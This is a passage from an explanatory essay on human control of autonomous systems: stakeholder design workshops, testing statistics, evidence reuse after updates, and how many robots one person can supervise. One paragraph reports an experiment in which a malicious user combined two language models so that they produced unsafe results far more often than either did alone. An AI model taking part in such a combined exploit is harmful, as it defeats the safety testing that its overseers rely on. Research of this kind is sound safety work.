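It makes sense to use all three measures because they can give different results. A soldier who approves whatever the robot proposes may feel fully in control without knowing enough to judge the proposals. A team may also behave well by luck, and the soldier will then approve of its decisions despite having had little influence on them. People who know how a mission turned out may also judge its decisions by the result, which weakens the third measure.

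TNO's trial collected remarks from the soldiers but no scores. Their comments about approvals concern experienced control, and their difficulty following a distant robot is also relevant to moral ability. The workshop recorded the soldiers' values, but the researchers did not report whether the soldiers found the team's decisions appropriate. The study therefore gives designers useful leads but no baseline to compare the next version against.

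The study has other limits. Eight people took part, all of them soldiers, although the researchers' method calls for ethicists and representatives of civilians. The robot was imaginary, so the soldiers were responding partly to guesses about future technology. The study covers only an early design round. It shows how to turn comments into requirements, but not whether meeting those requirements would give soldiers more control.

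No civilians took part in the study, which matters for its finding about approvals. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) reports Manders-Huits's objection that value-sensitive design cannot separate genuine moral values from the preferences and whims of the people consulted. She and other critics want designers to adopt an explicit ethical framework. The soldiers' wish for fewer approvals is a reasonable preference about workload, and overwork can make their decisions worse. But a resident behind one of the doors might well want a soldier to approve each entry.

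### A model that votes

TNO's researchers had to interpret what the soldiers said before they could change the design. Another approach turns people's judgements directly into a decision rule. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) did this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that distribute it. On a busy day each dispatcher had to place over 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose the most convenient recipient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted a program that would share the food more fairly without sending volunteers on much longer drives.

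Twenty-three participants joined, made up of three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. In a one-hour session, each saw 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients and chose which of the two should get a donation. The pairs differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since the last delivery. From these choices, software learned a formula for each person:

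score = β₁ × travel time + β₂ × poverty rate + …

Each β is a weight for how much the person cares about that factor. If someone keeps choosing the poorer area despite a longer drive, the software raises the weight on poverty relative to travel time.

In a second session, participants wrote scoring rules by hand, which made some of them notice inconsistencies in their earlier answers. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their formulas. In a third session of 60 to 90 minutes, participants saw how well their formulas and handwritten rules predicted their answers to 50 new comparisons. Of the 15 people who reached this session, ten chose the formula to represent them and five chose their own rules.

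For each new donation, every person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the program combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With *m* options, the option a model ranks first gets *m* − 1 points, the second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to zero. Suppose one model ranks three charities A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. Charity A gets 2 + 0 points, B gets 1 + 2 and C gets 0 + 1, so B wins.

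The votes were weighted by group, since participants thought that influence should depend on a group's role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. There were only three staff, so each had about 15% of the votes, compared with less than 2% for each donor. The program shows a dispatcher the top twelve organisations and the reasons for their ranking, and the dispatcher makes the final choice.

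Lee and colleagues had not yet put the program into use, so they tested it by replaying records of 1,760 past donations. The program spread donations more evenly than human dispatchers had, lowering the Gini index from 68 to 42, where 0 means that every organisation receives the same number and 100 means that one receives everything. It also sent food to poorer areas and reduced the median distance from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

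The program produced its recommendations in five seconds, and none of the 23 participants had to be present, which is an advantage over a workshop if many similar decisions follow. But the method relies on a short list of factors that people can understand, and Lee and colleagues did not consider it ready for decisions that must happen within a second. A food charity can list most of what matters beforehand, but a soldier deciding whether a robot should enter a room may be responding to a sound or smell that nobody thought to list.

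### How faithful are such models?

The learned formulas matched an average of about 83% of their owners' answers to the new comparisons, across the 14 people with results. The best formula matched 94% and the worst 56%, barely better than chance. The handwritten rules of the participant with the worst formula did much better, at 80%.

The way researchers put the question also affected the answer, so whoever designs such a study can influence its result. One staff member favoured poor areas when she wrote rules, but when she compared pairs she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She eventually chose the formula based on her comparisons because she found it more practical, though another person might have felt that the handwritten rules expressed their values better.

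In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how people reach these judgements. They interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Half used thresholds or other patterns that a simple weighted sum does not capture. For instance, someone might ignore small differences in age but care a great deal about large ones. Six were unsure of their judgements, and four changed their opinions during the interview. Most thought AI could be useful for these decisions, but 17 of the 20 wanted it used cautiously, with significant human oversight.

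A change of opinion can reflect more careful thought rather than a fault in the data, as it did for the volunteer who stopped caring about the size of organisations. Lee and colleagues designed their sessions to encourage such reflection. Changes of opinion become a problem when researchers collect answers once, quickly, and treat them as settled. Rushing also removes some of the reflection that made the judgements worth collecting.

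A decision rule can also have effects that people do not see when they compare cases two at a time. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) describes a scoring system that Freedman and colleagues (2020) built from stakeholders' comparisons of patients. The researchers meant it only to break ties between possible sets of transplants. In early tests, it reduced the chances of a match most for patient-donor pairs who were already hard to match because of their blood groups. Stakeholders would need to see results like these, as well as the individual comparisons, before they could properly endorse the rule.

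### Newer tools

Recent work has made parts of the process faster. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) write human values as goals and translate them into precise rules that software can check for conflicts. They demonstrated the approach on a network of medical body sensors. A tool like this might have flagged the tension in TNO's list between less communication and more awareness, but people would still have to decide which requirement should take priority.

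Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, increased the number of contributors in a different way. They approached 236 researchers, obtained 61 language models that the contributors had trained for their own purposes, and combined up to 32 of them. The best combinations beat the strongest conventional models in the comparison by up to 15%, and did especially well on tests about diverse cultures and values. However, the contributors were academics who already had models to share. Supplying a model is also different from examining how the combined system decides a hard case and asking for a change, so the experiment broadened participation in building the system more than control over its decisions.

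### People, hours and money

WeBuildAI gives the most detailed record of the time and money that participation takes. Participants who finished spent four to five hours in individual sessions, in addition to the comparisons they did online, and the researchers offered them $10 an hour. The sessions totaled roughly 80 hours, or about $800. Participants' pay was probably a small part of the project's total cost, since the paper has eleven authors and the research took a year.

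Other projects suggest a similar scale for the early steps. *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026) reports on workshops about walls and rooms that change shape. Twenty graduate students in four groups spent three hours each, 60 hours in total, and the researchers drew eleven values from the discussions, many of them in tension with one another. Keswani and colleagues paid each participant at least $20, so the interviews cost at least $400 before analysis. Van Diggelen and colleagues gave no hours or costs for their study, which required eight soldiers to attend twice.

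Work on weapons can take far longer. Verdiesen spent six years on her doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), while also holding posts in the Dutch army. The thesis combined theory, expert interviews, a study in which people deliberated about values, and a simulation of pre-flight planning and post-flight evaluation. Much of her time went into general theory, so six years is not an estimate of how long it takes to refine one weapon, but the project still ended with a simulation rather than a finished system.

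The right people may be unable to come even when sessions are short and the pay is low. Lee and colleagues left out the people who eat the donated food, partly because the charity had no contact details for them, and relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent them. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers planned to recruit more widely next time, and noted that people in disadvantaged communities may lack the time or resources to take part.

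It is also hard to keep participants. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "participation fatigue" when repeated consultations bring no tangible results. In WeBuildAI, eight of the 23 participants left after the first session or two because their schedules or jobs changed. An army that wanted the same eight soldiers for each new version of a robot would face similar losses as people moved to other posts. Their replacements would need time in the simulator before they could say much about the design.

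## Must that work be repeated for every system?

If an army had to bring eight soldiers back for every robot it bought, it would soon not have enough soldiers. Whether the work must be repeated that often depends on whether "every system" means every copy, every type or every context. Most of what the soldiers learn about one copy applies to every other copy of that type, but less of it may apply to another manufacturer's robot or to a new setting. A software update may also change how every copy makes decisions. Technically, each update creates a new type, but it helps to count updates separately because a design may last for years while its software changes every week.

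All the copies share the same way of deciding, and refinement changes that, so each copy does not need to be refined separately. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, describes the fear among campaigners against killer robots that anyone who got the AI to work in one drone could copy it to hundreds of thousands and carry out targeted mass killings. But copying spreads a correction just as easily. If residents persuade the designers that a robot should announce itself before entering a home, one software change makes every robot do so.

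### An invented fleet

Suppose an organisation has 100,000 autonomous machines that each make 10 consequential decisions a day. A refinement round takes one team four weeks, and a team works 50 weeks a year. These numbers are invented to show which quantities matter.

| What gets a separate round | Rounds | Teams needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy, once | 100,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 types in 8 contexts, with 4 updates a year | 160 | 13 |
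| 40 types in 20 contexts, with 50 updates a year | 40,000 | 3,200 |

The last two rows come from the same formula:

teams = types × contexts × updates per year × 4 ÷ 50

The calculation does not include the number of copies, so with five types the organisation could grow from 100,000 machines to a million and still need only 13 teams. At five people per team, that is 65 employees, which a large company or a defence ministry could afford. The 3,200 teams in the last row would need 16,000 people who know how to run such a study.

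Updates account for the largest part of the difference. If the organisation with 40 types in 20 contexts updated its software four times a year instead of 50, it would need 256 teams. Weekly updates also cause a delay that extra teams cannot remove. While a team spends four weeks examining one version, programmers write about four more. The organisation can either hold every version back for a month or release versions that nobody has finished examining.

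The teams also need people to consult. If each round involved eight participants, as TNO's did, the programme with 160 rounds would have to fill 1,280 places a year, and the one with 40,000 rounds 320,000.

The four-week figure could be too low or too high. The food-donation program took a year, and at that pace even 160 rounds would occupy 160 teams. Later rounds should go faster, because a team already has its scenarios and knows what earlier participants cared about. Many updates, such as a change to a battery gauge, also have no bearing on moral decisions and don't need a workshop.

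*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and suggests ways to sort updates. An organisation could use screening rules to decide which evidence remains valid after a change, or a change control plan to authorise a limited range of modifications in advance. If nine out of ten updates could safely skip the round, only 320 teams would be needed instead of 3,200. But it is hard to know which updates can skip it, since retraining a model to recognise lorries better might also change how it treats ambulances.

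### One fault in every copy

Sharing software across machines saves work, but it also spreads any error in the software to all of them. The hypothetical fleet makes a million decisions a day, so if its software gets one decision in 10,000 wrong, the fleet makes 100 errors a day. If the organisation takes ten days to notice the fault, correct it and update every machine, the fleet will have made 1,000 errors by then.

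The people who work with the machines may struggle to notice a pattern of mistakes. Each copy would make a mistake about once in 1,000 days, so a soldier with five robots would see one about every 200 days and could easily blame bad luck. To see the pattern, someone has to collect reports from across the fleet.

An average also doesn't show how such errors cluster. A hundred thousand people would not all make mistakes for the same reason, but copies of one system run into trouble together, as the robotaxis did in the Beijing hailstorm. Most of a day's errors might therefore happen in one town on a foggy morning.

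Richard and colleagues warn that fleets built on one or two foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks) can fail together, and that tests of a single system cannot reveal this. One protection they discuss is buying from several suppliers, but this adds types and therefore refinement work. If the fleet consisted of five types with 20,000 copies each, a fault in one type would cause 20 errors a day instead of 100, but refinement would take five times as many rounds. An organisation without the resources to refine five types properly might do better with one type that it has examined well.

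### How many clean trials are enough?

Before release, testers can put the software through many situations and count the errors. Suppose it fails with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, testers set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

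The rule of three is that after *n* independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

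The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a test of this length would come out clean at most 5% of the time, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the software's failure rate is within the bound.

A short test without failures cannot rule out a high failure rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that a software agent that has completed ten tasks without a failure could still fail up to 25.9% of the time. The paper uses the exact formula because the approximation is inaccurate for small numbers of tests. By the same calculation, a drone that hit its target on all three attempts in the Ukrainian ministry's September test could still miss up to 63% of the time.

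Showing that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error. If a person needs a minute to judge each one, that is 500 hours of work, or about four weeks' work for three people. Testing all 160 combinations of type, context and update this way would keep 40 people busy all year, in addition to the 13 refinement teams.

Software that passes might still make close to 100 errors a day across the fleet, because the test excludes only higher rates. To lower that bound to one error a day, testers would need three million error-free trials, which would take 25 years of one person's working time for a single version in a single context. A larger fleet needs longer tests to keep the same bound on daily errors, but it needs no extra rounds of refinement.

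*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* makes a similar point with a failure rate of only 0.5% per action. Over 1,000 unattended actions, that rate gives five expected failures and a 99.3% chance of at least one.

Ordinary use could supply trials quickly, since the invented fleet makes 30,000 decisions in 43 minutes, but someone still has to judge whether those decisions were right. If a person approved each action and stopped the bad ones, a record without failures may reflect only the reviewer's care. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that an operator who wants to let an agent work unattended needs to know its failure rate without the reviewer.

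The rule of three applies only when a test finds no failures, and long tests usually find some. Testers then want to know how likely a new kind of failure is in use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper estimate of this probability, which testers update as results come in. They stop testing once the estimate falls below a chosen threshold. A number of trials fixed in advance cannot guarantee that the probability is this low without assumptions about what the system will encounter, because there might always be a long tail of rare failures.

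For the gravest harms, it is impractical to show that a system is safe enough through harm-free trials alone. Zhao and colleagues give one death in ten billion miles as a plausible safety target for driverless cars. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take 30 billion miles without a death. Waymo's whole fleet was driving four million miles a week in February. At that rate it would need more than 140 years, and the cars' software would change during that time.

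### How much evidence survives a change?

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence of reliability only if they come from the same software version, and it requires some road testing for every new version of a driverless car. Results from earlier versions of a component that has learned from data will probably be no help, because engineers cannot explain the models well enough to say what carries over.

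*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the most precise estimate for a change of context. Its example is a driverless car that has operated through a winter and will drive in the same city in summer with the same software. Difficult situations make up 14% of its winter driving and 9% of its summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The assessor also starts out 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is below 1 in 10,000. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with these beliefs.

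After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and that further winter driving adds less and less. That is a modest reduction in testing, given that the move is to easier conditions on familiar roads. A record from a quiet suburb would presumably replace much less of the testing needed for a war zone. The researchers leave software updates to future work.

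Keeping part of the system unchanged may preserve more of the evidence. Many driverless cars have a separate safety subsystem with a simple job, such as stopping the car, and engineers may be able to check this subsystem by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if it prevents most accidents, assessors might treat the car's failure rate as roughly constant while the rest of the software changes. They call this a first approximation, because new driving software changes which failures the subsystem has to catch. The approach also suits collision risks better than privacy or fairness risks, which often have no equivalent of an emergency stop.

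Refinements can become outdated too. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a user of AI coding agents recorded 118 failures in six weeks and later replayed five of them on a current model. In three cases the failure did not return, with or without the fix. In another it returned every time unless an automatic check stopped it. With only three runs per condition, the result is suggestive at best. Still, a team that inherits a list of requirements from an earlier version may have to check which ones are still needed.

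### What counts as the same context?

The invented fleet has eight contexts, but someone has to decide where one context ends and another begins. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that in military settings, small changes in context can greatly affect the moral assessment. It matters whether an operation is defensive or offensive, lethal or not, secret or not, and whether civilians are present. Four yes-or-no features make 16 contexts, and ten would make 1,024. With five types and four updates a year, 1,024 contexts would require about 1,640 teams.

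In practice, a team would group similar contexts and examine one from each group. Testers group inputs the same way, and Richard and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In their example, planning software proposes to reassign two military units. A maintenance unit would move between support areas, and a unit protecting the main force would leave an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who groups both as "reassign a unit" might check only the maintenance unit's move, which is harmless.

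A commander may not know which contexts the testers covered. Schraagen describes a coalition commander who has to decide whether to use a system that another country developed. Experts say they have tested it thoroughly, but their test conditions may not resemble the battlefield.

Restricting where a machine may operate reduces the number of contexts. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of Goalkeeper, a naval anti-missile system that fires autonomously only on open water and against fast incoming missiles. Such restrictions work less well for machines that are valuable because they can operate anywhere, such as delivery drones or general-purpose software agents.

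Differences in local values can create new contexts even where the physical setting is the same. Residents of one town might welcome a drone that films the street after a burglary, while residents of the next might object. If the fleet worked in 200 towns and each needed its own round, five types with four updates a year would take 320 teams. Designers could reduce the work by refining each type once for all towns and letting each town choose some settings, such as how long the drone keeps its footage, but this only helps with disagreements that the designers foresaw.

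### Machines that learn, and machines in groups

The argument for not repeating the work on every copy assumes that the copies stay alike. Schraagen doubts that commanders would accept weapons that rewrite their own rules, because nobody could predict what the weapons would do. Software that only accumulates memory changes less and is harder to rule out. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that tracks ships at sea through successive watches. It stores its own inferences along with its observations and passes both to the next officer without marking which is which. The inferences affect what the system does next, but they did not exist when testers examined it. The software version has not changed, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the memory would preserve the tested state but defeat the system's purpose.

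If each of the 100,000 copies learned separately and drifted far enough, each would become a separate type. The organisation would again face 8,000 team-years of work, and would have to repeat it as the copies kept learning. It could avoid this by collecting what the copies learn and releasing it to all of them in a single update. Richard and colleagues also describe keeping a frozen twin of the version that testers approved. Testers periodically run a sample of real inputs through the twin and compare its behaviour with the working copy's. This at least shows which copies have drifted enough to need attention.

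Groups pose a different problem, because machines that behave well alone may not do so together. In a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which Richard and colleagues recount, two language models each complied with a malicious user's requests less than 3% of the time. When the user combined them, 43% of attempts produced unsafe results. The user was deliberately exploiting the combination, so the figure is not an estimate of how often cooperating robots would go wrong by accident. But the experiment shows that testing two models separately can miss what they do as a pair.

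Examining every combination quickly becomes impossible. Five types form 10 pairs and 40 types form 780, not counting larger groups. The number of copies also matters, since a swarm of 500 drones may jam a street or frighten a crowd in ways that five would not. Even a test of the whole group may be inconclusive. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that in seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

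### Is there enough capacity to test?

In war, a four-week round can be too slow, however many teams there are. If an enemy introduces a new jammer, a drone unit may want changed software within days, and people could die while it waits for a workshop. A plan that authorises certain changes in advance would help with the kinds of change its writers expected. For any other change, the commander has to choose between a tested version that no longer works and a new one that few people have examined.

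Automated tests can keep up with frequent updates better than workshops can. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a scheme for personal software agents in which each changed version must complete at least five test runs, and the current version stays in use if no changed version passes. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that companies run each test case three to five times before a release, because language models can respond differently to the same input. Every run of a safety case must succeed. When an agent fails in use, experts write a new test case, and nobody may drop a failing case to get a release approved.

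Such schemes are useful for catching failures that people already know about. A case that passes five runs could still have a failure rate as high as 45%, so confidence has to come from testing many varied cases. The schemes also cannot replace refinement with stakeholders, because a test can only check a decision against a standard that someone has already set.

There are few public figures on how often organisations update their autonomous systems or how many people they employ to test them. Richard and colleagues describe current testing practice as largely ad hoc, and cite failures that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in their own evaluation programmes in July 2026. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues conclude that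 documented methods cannot support broad claims about how systems of this kind will behave, though mature methods might support narrow claims about a defined mission.

Ukraine uses more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems, which gives a rough idea of the scale. If each round takes four weeks, and each system has one context and four updates a year, refining 70 systems would take about 22 teams. With weekly updates, it would take 280. A defence ministry at war could perhaps find 22 teams, but 280 teams would need soldiers and engineers whom its drone units also need.

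## How many autonomous systems can one person supervise at once?

Every copy of a machine in use may need a person's attention, so extra copies can add to the work of supervision, even though they added nothing to the work of refining a type in the invented fleet. How many machines one person can handle depends mainly on how long each can work alone and how long the person must spend on it when it needs help.

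### The fan-out formula

Suppose a search robot can work for five minutes before it gets stuck or starts to do its job badly. This is its neglect time. The soldier in charge then needs 30 seconds to see what is wrong and give new instructions, which is the interaction time. While the first robot works alone, the soldier has time for ten other interactions of 30 seconds, so ten other robots can each have one. Counting the first robot, the soldier can manage 11:

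fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 300 ÷ 30 + 1 = 11

Olsen and Goodrich proposed fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), using the equivalent formula (interaction effort + neglect tolerance) ÷ interaction effort. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues rewrote it with the two times in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005) and described the result as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. An ordinary car has a fan-out of about one because its driver can hardly look away.

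Neglect time depends on the standard people set for the robots' work. If the soldier wants better work and can therefore leave each robot for only two minutes, fan-out drops from 11 to five. Neglect time also depends on what people measure. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot may be closing in on its target quickly while heading into a dead end. A search robot could also clear rooms at a good pace while filming residents who have asked it to leave. Designers who measured only its speed would overestimate how long a person could responsibly ignore it.

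In a mixed team, one demanding robot can make the whole team too much for one person to supervise. Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can work alone for as long as the person needs to attend to all the others. A team of 11 robots fails this check if one can work alone for only two minutes and the other ten need a total of five minutes of attention.

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, measured how many robots people could keep going. Groups of eight people raced for prize money, each using 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. The researchers counted how many robots were active on average:

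| Simulated robot | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

The controls were the same throughout, so the sixfold difference came from the robots and the maze. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robot, its fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, which means people could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

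Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving robots alone until they stopped. This method overestimated neglect time because, in practice, people stepped in before a robot got stuck and gave shorter tasks to robots they did not trust. A manufacturer's figure for how long a machine can run unattended may be too high for the same reasons.

Other experiments with individually controlled robots also give small numbers. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 in a search-and-rescue task when the robot could plan and 1.66 when it could not. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots.

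### What happens when requests pile up

The formula assumes that robots need help one at a time, but in practice three might need it in the same minute and none in the next five. Queueing theory makes it possible to estimate the resulting delays.

Suppose each machine asks for help every ten minutes on average, and helping takes 30 seconds on average. Each machine then takes up 5% of the person's time, so 14 machines take up 70% and 18 take up 90%. In the simplest queue, requests arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random. The average wait before the person turns to a request is then:

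average wait = *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*) × average time per request

Here *ρ* is the fraction of time the person is busy. With 14 machines, the wait is 0.7 ÷ 0.3 × 30 = 70 seconds.

| Machines | Time the person is busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 30 seconds | 18% |
| 14 | 70% | 70 seconds | 38% |
| 18 | 90% | 4.5 minutes | 74% |
| 19 | 95% | 9.5 minutes | 86% |

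Going from 14 machines to 18 makes the average wait almost four times as long, because a person who is busy 90% of the time can rarely work through a sudden cluster of requests before the next cluster arrives. With 20 machines the person has no spare time, and the queue keeps growing.

A wait of 4.5 minutes may only annoy the passenger of a parked taxi. But if a robot has found a casualty and the operator does not decide within a minute whether it should stay or go on, the robot will do whatever its designers chose as the default. With 18 machines, about three-quarters of such requests would not be answered in time, even though a person was nominally in charge of all the machines.

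This queueing model applies when requests keep coming at the same rate however many are already waiting, as with a drone whose camera keeps finding people while its earlier requests are unanswered. A robot that stops and waits for help sends no new requests, so the queue is shorter. If each machine's next request comes on average ten minutes after it last received help, the average wait is 36 seconds with 14 machines and just over a minute with 18, but two or three of the 18 are standing still at any moment.

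Sharing a queue also helps. If two people took requests from the same 36 machines, instead of looking after 18 each, the average wait would fall from 4.5 minutes to about two, because neither would sit idle while the other had a backlog. Remote-assistance centres for robotaxis can benefit from this. However, people who share a queue will often have to help a machine they have not been following, so they may need longer to understand its situation.

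### The time it takes to catch up

Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They think understanding the situation is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become. As the team grows, the person remembers less about each robot, so each interaction takes longer.

Even a short delay matters when the person is already busy. If the person needs ten seconds to catch up before each 30-second task, 14 machines in the simple queue would take up 93% of the person's time instead of 70%, and the average wait would rise from 70 seconds to more than nine minutes. One person could not keep up with 18 machines, which would need 120% of their time.

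*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) included such delays in its predictions of how many identical, independent drones one person can control. The predicted number fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost time when they were no longer aware of a drone's situation. It still fell by 36% under management by exception, in which the machine handles routine matters and the person steps in only when necessary. These reductions would lower a fan-out of 11 to about seven, or in the worst case to fewer than four.

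Software can choose which robot the person should help next, but Olsen and Goodrich point out drawbacks. If it shows the robots in turn, an urgent case may have to wait. If it ranks them by lack of progress, a robot with a broken wheel will keep returning to the top of the list. The person may also take longer to catch up when the software chooses, because they don't know why it picked that robot.

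### Recent studies of individual control

*FleetScape* (2026) describes a mixed-reality table for supervising inspection drones. Its designers used fan-out to choose how many drones to include in their study. In three pilot studies, each drone needed the operator about once every 263 seconds. Taking manual control after a collision warning or loss of GPS took 38 seconds, including five to understand the situation. Replanning a route took 51 seconds, and launching a recharged drone took five seconds.

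About half of the interactions were launches, so the average interaction must have lasted between 22 and 28 seconds. Dividing 263 by these figures gives a fan-out of 9 to 12, close to the 8 to 12 robots from earlier work. But the interactions were mostly technical tasks. If each one took another 20 seconds because the operator had to consider, say, the privacy of people below, fan-out would fall to about 6.

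Some robots need much less help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much human help a robot needed while learning to handle objects. In a test-tube task, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in almost 23 minutes. Ten such robots would occupy one operator 31% of the time, and ten doing a disk task would occupy the operator only 8.5% of the time. By the same calculation, one operator would be fully busy with 32 robots in the first task or 117 in the second. *Reverse to Advance* scaled these figures up from a single robot and, according to the paper, averages do not limit how many alerts arrive at once or how long they wait.

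The formula also leaves out how people react to the number of systems they supervise. In *From One to Many* (2024), participants interacted with the active robots in a swarm. When more robots were active, participants found the task harder, particularly in longer sessions, and became more emotionally aroused. A fan-out measured over 20 minutes might therefore be too high for a whole shift.

### A hundred vehicles at Fort Campbell

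The best-known evidence that one person can direct far more machines comes from OFFSET, a programme on swarm tactics run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. OFFSET held its final field exercise in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

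Two commanders took turns directing a swarm of small ground vehicles and drones. Both had worked on the system since 2017 and knew it well. Whoever was in command wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table, but could not see the vehicles directly.

Most orders were prepared "tactics" for a group of vehicles, such as surveying the outside of a building. The commander picked a tactic and a place, and software could then choose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras. The vehicles planned their own routes, and drones could swap places when a battery ran low. Before each mission, the team combined tactics into a plan with several phases, which the commander started when the time seemed right. Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+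 Robots, Study Finds* (2024).

The researchers collected workload data in 12 shifts. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. Software used these to estimate workload every five seconds, with a score of 60 or more counting as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 showed overload. Adams and colleagues give this as 3.2%, although 377 divided by 12,181 is 3.1%.

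Overload was rare on average but came in clusters, and it occurred in eight of the 12 shifts. For 35 minutes on 16 November, visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16.2% of the estimates from that period showed overload. The commander was sending new orders to get vehicles that had blocked one another moving again, and trying to work out which returning vehicles had finished their tasks and which the simulated enemy had disabled.

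The longest period of overload came the following day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The mobile network linking the vehicles kept failing, and the commander was struggling to issue orders to about 30 simulated vehicles. Around half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles carrying out tasks, and workload stayed mostly in the normal range. In this exercise, faults and exceptions affected the commander's workload more than the number of vehicles did.

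The figure of 100 also needs qualification. On the main days of data collection, the team had between 81 and 93 physical vehicles. In the measured shifts with one commander, the number in use exceeded 100 only when simulated vehicles were included, and these could not block one another or crash. The two commanders together directed the largest physical swarm, which had 140 vehicles. One said that sharing the job lowered their workload, while the other felt busier because they had to coordinate. Many other people changed batteries, monitored safety and ran the communications.

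The workload estimates are uncertain too. The headset could not track eye movements, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. One of the commanders considered visual work the largest part of the load. The noise meter failed repeatedly, and stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. The study had only two participants, both developers of the system, so it shows that experts can do the job but does not establish how many vehicles an ordinary soldier could direct.

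### Why group commands go further

When each robot needs its own instructions, the operator's work grows in proportion to the number of robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* explains that it grows more slowly when one command can go to many robots at once. If a command takes 30 seconds to give, sending it to 20 robots at once takes 1.5 seconds per robot. The fan-out limit then applies to groups instead of individual robots, so with a neglect time of five minutes, a person could manage 11 groups of 20, or 220 robots.

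The advantage disappears when robots need individual decisions. Both OFFSET commanders said that picking out particular vehicles added to their workload, and one felt "red lined" when doing it repeatedly. In one shift, that commander had to launch only simulated drones from a list that also contained real ones. A mistake could have endangered the safety crew standing near the real drones. The software assigned real and simulated vehicles alike, so the commander had to select the simulated ones one at a time.

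Large numbers in descriptions of swarm software call for caution. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) describes a company's system that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft, with a person approving consequential actions. If each aircraft needed one 30-second approval every ten minutes, that person would have 100 minutes of work every ten minutes. They could keep up only if approvals were rare or covered many aircraft at once. It is a further question whether one order for a whole group still gives people control over the moral decisions within it.

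### Printed tags in place of people

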